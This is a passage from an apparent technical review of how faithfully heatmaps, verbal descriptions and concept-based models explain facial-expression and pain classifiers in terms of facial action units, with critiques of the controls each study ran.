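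Breuer and Kimmel then gave the network a new output layer and trained it to detect action units, and 97.54 per cent of its yes-or-no predictions were correct. Most action units are absent from most faces, so a program that always predicts "absent" would also score highly. If a face shows four of 50 units, that program is right 92 per cent of the time. Still, the network's features clearly contain a good deal of information about facial movements.

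The emotion classifier may not use this information. A filter could respond perfectly to AU12 and have no effect on "happy" because the later layers ignore it or another filter cancels it. Similarly, in the OSCAR study of face models, a person's sex was almost equally easy to read from the features of a model that relied on it and from those of the balanced model. One can test whether the classifier uses the filters that match AU12 by switching them off and comparing the change in the "happy" output with the change from switching off the same number of random filters. Kauffmann and colleagues similarly removed the feature maps in CLIP that respond to text, but neither study of facial filters removed any filters.

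### Turning maps into sentences

Newer systems use a language model to describe the result in words. In XFERa, GPT-4 receives the predicted emotion, the list of action units that passed the thresholds, and a prompt stating that the network focused on areas where these movements occurred. GPT-4 has no other access to the classifier, so its description can be clearer than the list but no more faithful to how the classifier works. The description also omits the thresholds and scores, which might have made a reader cautious.

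In their review, Georgiou and colleagues find that action units enter language-based models of facial expression only as text, for example when a program turns the recorded units into a description of the face. *TAG* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a list of detected action units and their boxes, which the user can't see. The model may not mention any other units, and is told to choose regions "based only on your visual impression". A reader of the result would naturally think that the model had found the movements by looking at the face. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test generated explanations by changing the action units, and find that freely written ones are unfaithful.

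One can also test a verbal explanation on the image itself. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) uses LRP to select the neurons that contribute most to a prediction and bases the explanation on them. Annotators then use rectangles to cover the features that the explanation mentions, hiding up to half of the image. If the prediction stays the same, those features weren't necessary for it. A changed prediction is harder to interpret, because hiding half of an image could change the prediction regardless of what was covered. Covering random areas of the same size would be a useful control.

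### What users learn from action unit explanations

*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such explanations with ordinary users. Its system, DEFAULTS, reads action units from a network trained on CK+, without computing an attribution, and presents them as words, such as "nose wrinkler", or as outlines on the face.

The researchers divided 280 people into seven groups of 40. Each group saw one kind of explanation or none. After some practice examples, the participants looked at 28 new faces and said which emotion each face showed and which emotion the classifier would predict. The classifier misclassified half of the faces.

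Nahulanthran and colleagues measured understanding by how often participants correctly guessed the classifier's answer. They counted trust as appropriate if a participant gave the same answer to both questions when the classifier was right, and different answers when it was wrong. The table compares each group with the participants who saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Guessing the classifier's answer | Appropriate trust |
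|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP or gradient map | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action units as outlines | No significant difference | Higher |
| Action units in words | Better | Higher |
| Words and outlines | Better | Higher |

The groups were about equally good at recognising emotions, so the benefit probably came from the explanations. Such explanations may help people notice when a classifier is about to make a mistake. For example, someone who sees a sad face and reads "lip corner puller" has good reason to expect the wrong answer.

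The part of DEFAULTS that detects action units receives the classifier's eight emotion outputs as part of its input, so its words can simply pass on the predicted label. They are therefore not evidence that the classifier relied on the lip corners. A program could ignore the face and print "cheek raiser, lip corner puller" whenever the classifier's answer is "happy", with a fixed phrase for every other emotion. After a few examples, people would guess nearly every answer correctly from these phrases, even if the classifier used only a lamp in the background. Jacovi and Goldberg's system that highlights punctuation marks when it is wrong is a similar example. Nahulanthran and colleagues could find out how much the label contributes by retraining the detector without the emotion outputs and repeating the study.

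The score for appropriate trust has another weakness. Because the classifier was wrong about half of the faces, someone could score 50 per cent by always giving the same answer to both questions or by always giving different answers. For a face that the classifier got wrong, any two different answers count as appropriate, even if both are incorrect.

Questionnaires are even weaker evidence. In a survey by Macchiarulo and colleagues, 77 per cent of 22 participants gave the highest rating when asked how much XFERa's explanations increased their confidence in the classifier, but the survey had no comparison group without explanations. Nahulanthran and colleagues included one and found no significant differences in how much people said they trusted the classifier. Ter Burg and Kaya asked people whether the explanations helped them understand how the model works, but people can sincerely answer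 yes after reading a convincing but wrong explanation.

A user study could provide evidence about faithfulness by asking participants to read the explanation and predict how the output would change if the lip corners in the photograph were lower, then showing them the classifier's answer for the edited face. If the explanation named AU12 and the output stayed the same, the explanation would have misled participants about that change, even if they had guessed the original answer correctly.

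## What audits of facial classifiers by action unit found

Since 2019, several groups have checked whether heatmaps for facial classifiers highlight the regions of the face where the relevant action units occur. In most of these audits, much of the attribution fell outside those regions.

### Bright patches on the neck and hair

Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, studied how a network distinguishes pain from happiness and disgust. They took VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise people, and trained it further on about 72,000 video frames from the BioVid dataset. The pain frames show people reacting to heat on the right arm. The happy and disgusted frames come from a separate part of the dataset, in which people posed emotions.

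In the best of five test rounds, the network classified 67 per cent of the frames correctly, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. It mistook 28 per cent of the happy faces for faces in pain. Subject leakage probably didn't inflate the accuracy. The test set contained 4,692 pain frames, exactly 17 people's worth at 276 frames each, so the researchers seem to have kept each person's pain frames together.

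LRP heatmaps of two pictures of one person in pain highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth for both "pain" and "happiness". LIME also highlighted areas outside the face. It marked part of the neck in one picture, and areas of hair in pictures from the UNBC-McMaster archive, as supporting the network's answer. For posed happiness and disgust from the Actor Study, LIME mostly highlighted the areas one would expect.

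Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades (2023) cite this work in *Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning* as showing that the network also used the background. That is plausible, because the pain frames and the emotion frames came from different recordings, and any difference in lighting or posture between them would have predicted the label. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, and some of the LIME maps show a fixed number of patches, the five highest-scoring, even if the fifth hardly matters.

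### Half of the relevance outside the box

Rieger and colleagues measured attributions across whole datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect eight action units related to pain, using posed faces from CK+ and the Actor Study. On actors left out of training, it had a higher F1 than OpenFace for all seven units that both programs detect. The team then calculated μ, the share of positive LRP relevance that falls inside a box around the part of the face relevant to the action unit.

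| Action unit | F1, Actor Study | μ, Actor Study | μ, CK+ | F1, UNBC | μ, UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 (brows lowered) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| AU6 (cheeks raised) | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| AU7 (eyelids tightened) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| AU9 (nose wrinkled) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| AU10 (upper lip raised) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
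| AU25 (lips parted) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| AU26 (jaw dropped) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| AU27 (mouth stretched open) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.34 | – | – |

Only six of the 23 averages exceed 0.5. The heatmap was bright on the white background near the bottom of some pictures in which the network correctly detected AU4. Rieger and colleagues conclude that the network's decisions don't make sense given what is known about faces, and suspect biased data or overfitting.

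The UNBC results show that μ reveals little about whether a detector works. UNBC contains spontaneous expressions of patients who were not in the network's training data, and the average F1 for the seven units is only 0.21, compared with 0.58 on the Actor Study. Yet the average μ is slightly higher on UNBC, at 0.46 compared with 0.41.

μ can be high even when F1 is low because μ excludes the network's errors. For AU9 on UNBC, the μ of 0.69 is based on 213 correct detections, while the F1 of 0.09 implies roughly 4,300 misses and false alarms.

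### From boxes to polygons

Finzel and colleagues applied the same kind of audit to this ResNet-18, but also drew tighter polygons around the relevant parts of the face. The table shows μ for both shapes.

| Action unit | CK+, box | CK+, polygon | Actor Study, box | Actor Study, polygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | 0.579 | 0.118 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| AU7 | 0.499 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.038 |
| AU9 | 0.492 | 0.195 | 0.293 | 0.084 |
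| AU10 | 0.350 | 0.339 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| AU25 | 0.413 | 0.211 | 0.457 | 0.175 |

AU4's μ fell the most from the box to the polygon. On CK+, it was the highest of all eight units with the box and the second lowest with the polygon. AU10's μ barely fell. Finzel and colleagues suggest that the network has learned the right region for AU10 even though it often fails to detect the movement. But the drop may be small only because the box and the polygon for AU10 cover nearly the same pixels.

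Even the box values depend on details of the procedure. For AU9 on CK+, Rieger and colleagues reported 0.736, while Finzel and colleagues reported 0.492. The two teams used different programs to find the landmarks that determine the boxes, which may explain part of the difference.

The second network in the study was a VGG-16 trained on a much wider mixture of posed and spontaneous faces. Finzel and colleagues tested it on actors who were not in its training data. For AU25, it had an F1 of 0.69 but a μ of only 0.036, which they take as a possible sign that it did not use the expected region. For AU10, its F1 was only 0.19, but its μ of 0.239 was the highest of all 13 units.

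Across the 13 units, the correlation between μ and F1 on these actors is −0.13, so detectors that work well don't tend to have more relevance in the expected place. μ seems to depend more on where the unit is on the face. The four units of the upper lip and lip corners (AU10, AU12, AU14 and AU15) have a μ between 0.21 and 0.24, although their F1 ranges from 0.13 to 0.58. Four units of the lips and chin (AU17, AU23, AU24 and AU25) have a μ below 0.04, and their F1 ranges from 0.05 to 0.69. This could happen if μ mainly reflected the size and position of the polygons.

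### Comparing two versions of a network

Heatmaps can also suggest what changes when a network learns a new task. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?*, Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-16 to recognise eight emotions from 273,269 web pictures. They then trained it to recognise pain from 900 pictures of patients in the UNBC-McMaster archive. They let this second round of training change all the convolutional layers in one version and none in another.

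The first version found 71 per cent of the pain faces and the second 54 per cent. The researchers then retrained only the output layers of both versions to recognise emotions again. The version whose convolutional layers had changed now missed more surprised and contemptuous faces.

To find out why, the researchers made LRP heatmaps of faces that only the unchanged version classified correctly. The two versions' maps often looked identical, so they subtracted one from the other and rescaled the difference to make it visible. The unchanged version's maps showed more relevance on the dimples (AU14) for contempt and on the raised upper eyelids (AU5) for surprise, neither of which is typical of pain.

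They treated these observations as hypotheses and tested them separately. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal features of the two versions to detect each action unit in CK+ faces. Raised eyelids (AU5) usually come with an open mouth in CK+, so they cut the mouth out of the pictures for that action unit.

| Probe for | F1 with the unchanged features | F1 with the features changed by pain training |
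|---|---|---|
| AU14 | 74.13 | 72.41 |
| AU5 | 84.36 | 83.87 |

The cropping is a good control because it stops a probe from detecting the mouth instead of the eyelids. But the drops are small, at 1.7 and 0.5 points. Their p-values are tiny, but they come from 500 random splits of the same pictures, which are not independent experiments. Prajod and colleagues also tested only these two units. Training on 900 pictures may have slightly degraded the features for every action unit, including those that matter for pain. A probe for AU4 or AU6 would have helped to rule this out.

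*Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection*, a later study by Prajod, Huber and André, used the same approach to compare two pain detectors, one trained on data from the UNBC patients and the other on data from BioVid's heat experiments.

| Detector trained on | Accuracy on UNBC | Accuracy on BioVid |
|---|---|---|
| UNBC | 83% | 59% |
| BioVid | 67% | 70% |

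The UNBC detector's heatmaps were brighter around the eyes, especially when they were closed. Earlier research had found that closed eyes indicate pain in UNBC, but many BioVid participants kept their eyes closed for most of the experiment. That could explain why the UNBC detector labelled 72 per cent of the BioVid faces without pain as "pain". Comparing its false alarms on faces with open and closed eyes would test this.

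### Twelve networks against Ekman's descriptions

The audit with the most networks is by Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*. They trained twelve networks to recognise six emotions in five posed datasets, including CK+, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Eleven networks had an accuracy between 80 and 84 per cent, and the twelfth reached 74 per cent. They then compared the heatmaps with facial anatomy:

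1. They divided each picture into about 30 patches and used LIME to score them, with black as the colour for missing patches.
2. They warped each heatmap onto a standard face, so that the eyes, nose and mouth were always in the same place.
3. They averaged the heatmaps for each network and emotion.
4. They kept only the brighter part of each average, using an automatic threshold.
5. They compared this part with a mask of the areas in which the action units for that emotion occur, according to Friesen and Ekman.

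The average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.25. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had reported 0.27 for the same twelve networks in an earlier version of the paper. InceptionV3 had the highest average overlap (0.31) and AlexNet the lowest (0.21). Among the emotions, disgust had the highest overlap (0.42) and fear the lowest (0.18). In the eight deeper networks, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, the attribution maps highlighted the mouth for nearly every emotion.

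Whether an overlap of 0.25 is low depends on the size of the regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40 per cent of the picture can be expected to share 16 per cent of it and together cover 64 per cent, which gives an overlap of about 0.25. If each covers 20 per cent, the expected overlap is 0.11. Comparing the heatmaps with masks for the wrong emotion would show how much of the overlap is specific to the right one.

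Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise expressions differently from people and tend to focus on smaller regions. The second claim rests on an average precision of 0.41 and an average recall of 0.38. Precision is the shared area divided by the highlighted area, and recall is the shared area divided by the mask's area. Recall divided by precision therefore gives the size of the highlighted region relative to the mask. But that size depends on the automatic threshold, and a lower one would have made the highlighted regions larger.

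The masks also mark where a face moves, which may differ from where people look for evidence. *Mapping the emotional face* measured how much individual parts of the face help people recognise emotions. For happiness, the most useful action units were around the mouth. The mask for happiness also includes the raised cheeks, so the heatmap of a network that relied only on the mouth would overlap less with the mask, even though the network resembled people. Fear is better evidence that the networks differ from people, because the raised upper eyelids helped people most, while the networks' average heatmap was brightest at the mouth and chin.

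More recent studies have mostly changed the attribution method. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias, uses the same averaging procedure but replaces LIME with gradient maps, which need one pass through the network per picture instead of more than 1,000. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Lorch, Gebele and Brune (2025) compared SHAP with LIME on facial emotion models. They found SHAP more consistent and reported that it highlighted regions that match action units, such as the mouth, eyes and cheeks. The match makes the SHAP maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

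Attributions are also hard to interpret when a face shows little expression. *A Full Transformer-based Framework for Automatic Pain Estimation using Videos* (2024) reported that heatmaps highlighted seemingly arbitrary areas at the start of an expression and more specific areas, often the mouth and eyes, as the pain progressed. The early maps do not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because a method that always divides up the output score must assign relevance somewhere, even when there is no movement to highlight.

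### Four explanations for a low relevance share

A detector of AU4 could have a μ of 0.1 for the brows for several reasons. The detector may rely on something else, such as the background. It may rely on the brows while the attribution method puts the relevance in the wrong place. The region drawn around the brows may be too small. Or the brows may have high scores, but many weak scores elsewhere add up to more. The same controls are useful when a heatmap overlaps poorly with a mask. The table shows which of these controls the five main audits ran.

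| Audit | Covered parts of the picture | Compared the map with a randomised network's | Corrected for area | Removed weak scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitz and colleagues | Only through LIME, in a few pictures | No | No | Only in LIME maps with the top five patches |
| Rieger and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Finzel and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Prajod and colleagues, on emotion and pain | Only to test the probes | No | Measured no regions | No |
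| Gaya-Morey and colleagues | Only through LIME | No | No | Yes |

The detector may rely on the wrong cue. The white background that Rieger and colleagues noticed would be easy to test by recolouring it, running the detector again, and comparing the change in output with the change from recolouring an equally large area elsewhere. If the AU4 output stays the same, the detector does not rely on the whiteness of the background in those pictures. Covering the brows would then show whether it relies on them. One would also have to cover the rest of the face, because the wrong cue could be another movement that often accompanies AU4. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, from whom both teams took μ, did run a test of this kind first.

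LIME partly performs this test because it removes patches of the image and reruns the network, so a positive score for a patch of hair reflects real changes in the output. But grey or black patches make the images look unnatural, and neither study that used LIME checked its findings with a more realistic edit.

The attribution is in the wrong place. One can test this by randomising the detector's weights and checking whether μ for AU4 stays near 0.118.

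This control matters most for the VGG-16, which had a μ of 0.036 for AU25. Finzel and colleagues explained this network with a preset combination of LRP rules that passes on only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Such rules can lose the information in the later layers. Weitz and colleagues used the same preset when they found similar heatmaps for pain and happiness, so the similarity may come from the rules rather than the network.

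Prajod and colleagues chose the LRP rules for their study of emotion and pain with this problem in mind, but did not randomise their own network. Subtracting two heatmaps gives some protection, since any pattern that LRP produces for both versions cancels out. However, rescaling the result can make a negligible difference look important.

The polygon drawn through the brow landmarks may be too small to cover all the visible evidence for AU4. Lowering the brows also creases the skin between and above them, and none of the 68 landmarks lies on the forehead. In CK+, about 80 per cent of the relevance inside the AU4 box fell outside the polygon. Some of it may have been on the creases, and some on parts of the face unrelated to AU4. Widening the polygon in small steps, and dividing μ by the area each time, would show whether the relevance is concentrated just outside the edge.

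Correcting for area could change the verdict on AU4 but might not help AU25. AU4's μ of 0.118 is better than an even spread of attribution if the polygon covers less than 11.8 per cent of the picture, which seems likely for the brows. For AU25, the polygon would have to cover less than 3.6 per cent. Parted lips in a tightly cropped face can cover about that much, which is the area of a rectangle a quarter as wide as the picture and a seventh as high.

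Outside facial analysis, *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares attribution methods against several kinds of mask and several measures of agreement, using artificial images and a medical dataset. Some methods highlight whole regions, some highlight boundaries and others produce diffuse maps, so here too a method's score depends partly on the kind of mask the researchers chose.

**Weak relevance is spread widely.** Finzel and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. One can calculate how much weak relevance it would take. Suppose a region covers a share a of the picture, all of the strong relevance falls inside it, and the weak relevance is spread evenly. The weak scores must then make up this share of the total:

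T = (1 − μ) / (1 − a)

If the AU4 polygon covers 5 per cent of the picture, a μ of 0.118 gives T = 0.882 / 0.95 = 0.93, so weak scores could explain the whole result only if they made up 93 per cent of the positive relevance. If they made up half, μ for the strong scores would be only about 0.19, and most of the strong relevance would still be outside the polygon. Recalculating μ at several thresholds would show which share is closer. Gaya-Morey and colleagues applied a threshold and found an average overlap of only 0.25, though they used a different attribution method and larger regions.

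## Intervening on action units, and training models to rely on them

None of the main audits followed up a suspicious heatmap by making a realistic change to the face. Other researchers have made such changes, and some have trained classifiers in ways meant to make their answers depend on action units.

### Covering the eyes or the mouth

Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022), in *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, tested three networks on photographs from two public datasets. They drew a surgical mask over each face, or a black bar over the eyes. They then retrained the networks on faces with the same covering and tested them again. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

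| Network and dataset | Uncovered | Mask | Mask, retrained | Eye bar | Eye bar, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Masking Network, FER-2013 | 74.1 | 33.0 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 68.5 |
| FER-with-CNNs, FER-2013 | 62.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 45.6 | 56.8 |
| Amending Representation Module, RAF-DB | 90.4 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 74.3 | 84.3 |

Without retraining, the last network lost 45 percentage points under the mask and 16 under the eye bar, which makes the lower face look almost three times as important as the eyes. With retraining, it lost only 8 and 6 points. As with remove-and-retrain, some of the original drop probably came from the pictures looking unfamiliar, but the retrained network may use the brows where the original used the mouth. The mask also covers everything from the nose to the chin and adds an object with its own colour and edges.

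With plain black patches, *FaceTopoNet* (2022) found that covering the eyes and covering the mouth reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Older studies disagree with each other too, according to the survey *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018). One found that covering the mouth reduced recognition of anger and sadness more than covering the eyes did, and another found the opposite.

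Results for happiness are more consistent. Qiu (2024), in *Leaving Some Facial Features Behind*, compared networks trained on masked faces with networks trained on uncovered ones. Across five types of network, those trained on masked faces had 35 to 63 per cent lower accuracy for happy faces but only 4 to 24 per cent lower accuracy for sad ones. (Qiu mentions a slight gain for sadness, but the results table shows none.) *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) tested parts of the face separately. The mouth was especially informative for happiness, anger and neutral faces, and the eyes for surprise. These two studies mainly show which parts of a face contain evidence of its expression, and these may not be the parts that a network trained on whole faces uses.

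Accuracy by emotion can also mislead when a covering pushes the classifier towards one answer. *Coherence Constraints in Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) describes a classifier that recognised only 35.6 per cent of angry faces when the mouth was covered, and sometimes mistook them for fearful ones. A classifier that used the shape of the face got 75.6 per cent right, although the paper lists only cases in which shape did better. If a covering made a classifier answer "fear" for every face, its accuracy on fearful faces would rise to 100 per cent, even though it had stopped using the face. Recording the raw output for each emotion would reveal such a shift.

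### Changing one movement at a time

Covering the mouth removes AU12, AU15 and every other mouth movement at once. Inagaki, Ito and colleagues changed one movement at a time in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (2022). They trained 40 networks on KDEF, a posed dataset from Sweden, and 40 on a similar dataset from Japan. They then used face-rendering software to add one of 20 action units to a neutral face, in 11 steps from absent to maximal, and recorded how each raw output changed.

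In both groups of networks, the "happy" output rose steadily as AU12 increased and fell when AU27 stretched the mouth open. Unlike a heatmap, this test distinguishes raised lip corners from lowered ones. For many other units, the two groups responded differently. Accuracy fell from 76 to 41 per cent when the Swedish-trained networks classified the Japanese faces, and from 75 to 50 per cent in the other direction. These differences in response partly explained which emotions the networks confused.

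Even this edit changes more than the intended movement. Pulling up the lip corners also bunches the cheeks and deepens the crease beside the nose, as it does in a real smile. The rendered face had the average skin texture of the Swedish photographs, so it may have been closer to the training images of one group of networks. People who pose an emotion usually move several parts of the face, so a face with a single movement is unlike most of the training images for either group.

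The starting point also matters, as it did for the two-cue classifier. Adding AU12 to a neutral face doesn't show whether a classifier needs AU12 to recognise a smile. Testing that would require starting with a smile and lowering only the lip corners.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) works in the opposite direction. It searches for small, realistic edits that change a classifier's answer, and a person then looks for what the edits have in common. For a smile classifier, the edits pointed to high cheekbones. The researchers confirmed that the classifier could label people with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and found that red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. Someone who saw a heatmap with bright cheeks would probably have named AU6, although these people weren't raising their cheeks. The search selects edits that change the answer, so it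 doesn't show how often cheekbones affect the answer in ordinary photographs.

### Training heatmaps to match action unit regions

If a classifier's heatmaps don't match facial anatomy, one can train it until they do. Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, do this without any action unit labels:

1. They look up which action units belong to the labelled expression. For happiness, these are raised cheeks, raised lip corners and parted lips.
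2. They use facial landmarks to draw a map A that is bright where those units occur.
3. They average all the feature maps of a late layer into one map T, which they call attention.
4. They train the network to classify the image and to make T resemble A.

The loss for an image with the correct label y is

−log p(y) + λ × [1 − cos(T, A)]

where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The cosine, cos(T, A) = Σ T × A / (‖T‖ × ‖A‖), is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall brightness.

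The table shows the results for APViT, a transformer, and for one of the convolutional networks.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT, RAF-DB | 91.00% | 91.03% | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| APViT, AffectNet | 60.62% | 62.28% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 with CAM, RAF-DB | 88.20% | 88.95% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 with CAM, AffectNet | 60.88% | 62.37% | 0.64 | 0.82 |

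Accuracy rose for all eleven models on both datasets, by up to 1.3 points on RAF-DB and 3.4 on AffectNet. For APViT on RAF-DB, the gain was one image out of 3,068. The baseline for the alignment figures is the score of a completely flat map, which is above 0. If A is 1 over a share a of the picture and 0 elsewhere, a flat map's cosine with A is √a, which is 0.55 when the regions cover 30 per cent.

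Belharbi and colleagues interpret the APViT result as a large shift in what the network focuses on, without a drop in accuracy. The network may instead be using the same evidence as before and have merely learned to satisfy the loss. Suppose a layer has two feature maps and the picture has two cells, mouth and background. The first map is (10, 0) and the second is (0, 1), so their average is T = (5, 0.5). Its cosine with A = (1, 0) is 0.995, almost perfect. But if the output is five times the second map's total, the classifier doesn't use the mouth at all.

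The loss also doesn't measure what a cell represents. In a late layer, a cell at the mouth can contain information from much of the picture. And A depends on the label rather than on the movements in the photograph. A network that recognised happy faces by their background could learn to place activity on the cheeks and lips whenever it detected that background.

The class activation maps, or CAMs, are somewhat better evidence, because they weight each feature map by its contribution to a category and the loss doesn't act on them directly. For the ResNet-50 in the table, the CAMs' alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.70 on RAF-DB, so the features that affect the answer seem to have moved as well. Covering the action unit regions before and after the special training would test this directly.

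### Setting an action unit to zero

Huynh and colleagues train their system, Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning (FACR), on the effect of an intervention rather than the appearance of an attribution map. A network turns the face into a list z with one number between 0 and 1 for each action unit, and a second part predicts the emotion or pain from that list. Removing AU4 means setting its number to 0 and running the second part again.

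A graph specifies what should happen. For each category c, it lists the units that ought to matter, each with a sign s that is +1 if the unit supports the category and −1 if it opposes it. Let f be the raw score for c, and fₖ the score after setting unit k to 0. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss:

sensitivity: the average of max(0, γ − s × (f − fₖ)) over the units in the list for c

invariance: the average of (f − fₖ)² over all other units

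The margin γ is the smallest change in score that avoids the first penalty. Suppose γ is 1 and the score for pain is 2. If setting AU4 to 0 lowers the score to 1.4, the change is 0.6 and the first penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If setting AU12 to 0 lowers the score to 1.7, the second penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, because AU12 isn't in the list for pain.

Pain is a good test because researchers have a formula for it, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score:

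PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU43 is closing the eyes. Huynh and colleagues label a frame of the UNBC-McMaster archive as pain if this score is above 0, so they know which six units determine the label. They tested on one patient at a time and trained on the other 24. The control is the same network without the two penalties.

| | Control | FACR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the six units | 0.08 | 0.57 |
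| Removing a listed unit moves the score in the right direction | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Removing another unit leaves the score nearly unchanged | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| AUC for detecting pain | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Agreement is the overlap between the units behind the model's pain predictions and the six in the formula. The AUC, or AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Agreement improves greatly, and Huynh and colleagues consider the loss in AUC acceptable. The result depends on how heavily the training weights invariance. With a quarter of the weight, agreement was 0.66, but only 32 per cent of the irrelevant removals left the score unchanged. The researchers had no separate patients for choosing this weight, so they set it by a rule and reported the alternatives.

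A detector that reproduced the pain label exactly would fail the sensitivity test on some frames. If a patient both lowers the brows and closes the eyes, removing either movement leaves the PSPI above 0, so the label is still "pain". The two-cue classifier still works without one of its cues for the same reason. To avoid the sensitivity penalty, FACR has to let each unit add to the score. That is sensible when the detector is unsure about each movement, but a low sensitivity need not be a fault, since the label itself can have one.

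### Faithful to the wrong graph

Few emotions have a formula like the one for pain, so the graph has to come from another source. For a test on seven categories, Huynh and colleagues learned it from AffectNet pictures with action unit labels from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. They trained FACR on these pictures and tested it on Aff-Wild2, a collection of videos. They also trained one version with the lists of units shuffled among the emotions and another with a graph from EMFACS, a set of expert descriptions of the units typical of each emotion.

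| Version | Agreement with the graph | Invoked units present in the frame | Macro-F1 for emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no penalties | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled graph | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| EMFACS graph | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The shuffled version agreed with its own wrong graph at 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the original graph shown in the table. FACR therefore becomes faithful to whatever graph it is given. The learned graph produced high agreement, but only 24 per cent of the units the model used were present in the frame.

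With the EMFACS graph, that figure rose to 59 per cent. A control scored with the same graph already reached 50 per cent, so most of the rise came from the graph rather than the training. The result also varied by emotion. For happiness, 78 per cent of the units invoked were present, compared with 30 per cent for sadness and 8 per cent for disgust. Happy faces made up 64 per cent of the frames.

Huynh and colleagues state that their metric tests fidelity to a supplied structure. The same graph defines the penalties and the score, so a high score shows that the training worked and carries over to new people. It isn't evidence that an ordinarily trained classifier relies on these units, or that the graph describes how people express emotions.

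The intervention also takes place inside the model, where it sets the number for AU4 to 0 without changing the brows in the photograph. If the first part of the network computed that number from a white background instead of the brows, setting it to 0 would still lower the pain score. FACR would still pass its test, although moving the brows in the photograph would not change the score. The test covers only the step from the number to the output. The step from the face to the number needs a separate test, which Huynh and colleagues leave to future work.

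### What else an action unit score can carry

FACR is a concept bottleneck model, meaning that it first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them. These models are appealing because anyone can read the concepts, but a concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network gives AU12 a score of 0.95 for a smile with a lamp on and 0.85 for a smile with the lamp off. Both count as "present", so the AU12 detector is perfectly accurate, but the next layer can use the score to detect whether the lamp was on.

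Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it contains extra information about another concept. One way to detect task leakage is to predict the label using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025).

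The pain experiment comes close to such a test. The control detected pain slightly better than FACR did, although the units it used were mostly not the six that define the label. Those other units may just occur alongside pain, or their values may have carried information about the brows and eyes despite being labelled as other units. The shuffled graph gives reason to suspect the same, since FACR recognised emotions no worse when training pushed it to use the wrong units for each emotion.

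Leakage can be greater when each concept is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, because a list can hold more extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured a task leakage of 0.098 for a model with embeddings and 0.052 for one with a plain concept layer, with one training run each. A third design scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts.

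*Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) introduces AGCM, a system for facial expressions that learns an embedding and a heatmap for each action unit. AGCM classified 94.40 per cent of RAF-DB correctly, compared with 67.04 per cent for a small network given only hand-crafted features such as action unit values.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, much of AGCM's 27-point advantage could be leakage, because AGCM learned its action units from OpenFace's output, which contains many mistakes. But some of the advantage may come from AGCM recognising the movements better than OpenFace does, which would be legitimate.

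Li and Mahmoud also covered parts of some faces. When the cheeks were hidden in two happy faces, AGCM's score for AU6 fell from 78 to 43 per cent in one and from 84 to 35 per cent in the other. They interpret the fall as the model shifting its attention to the visible mouth. The remaining score is reasonable, since raised cheeks usually accompany a smile, but it can't be based on the cheeks themselves.

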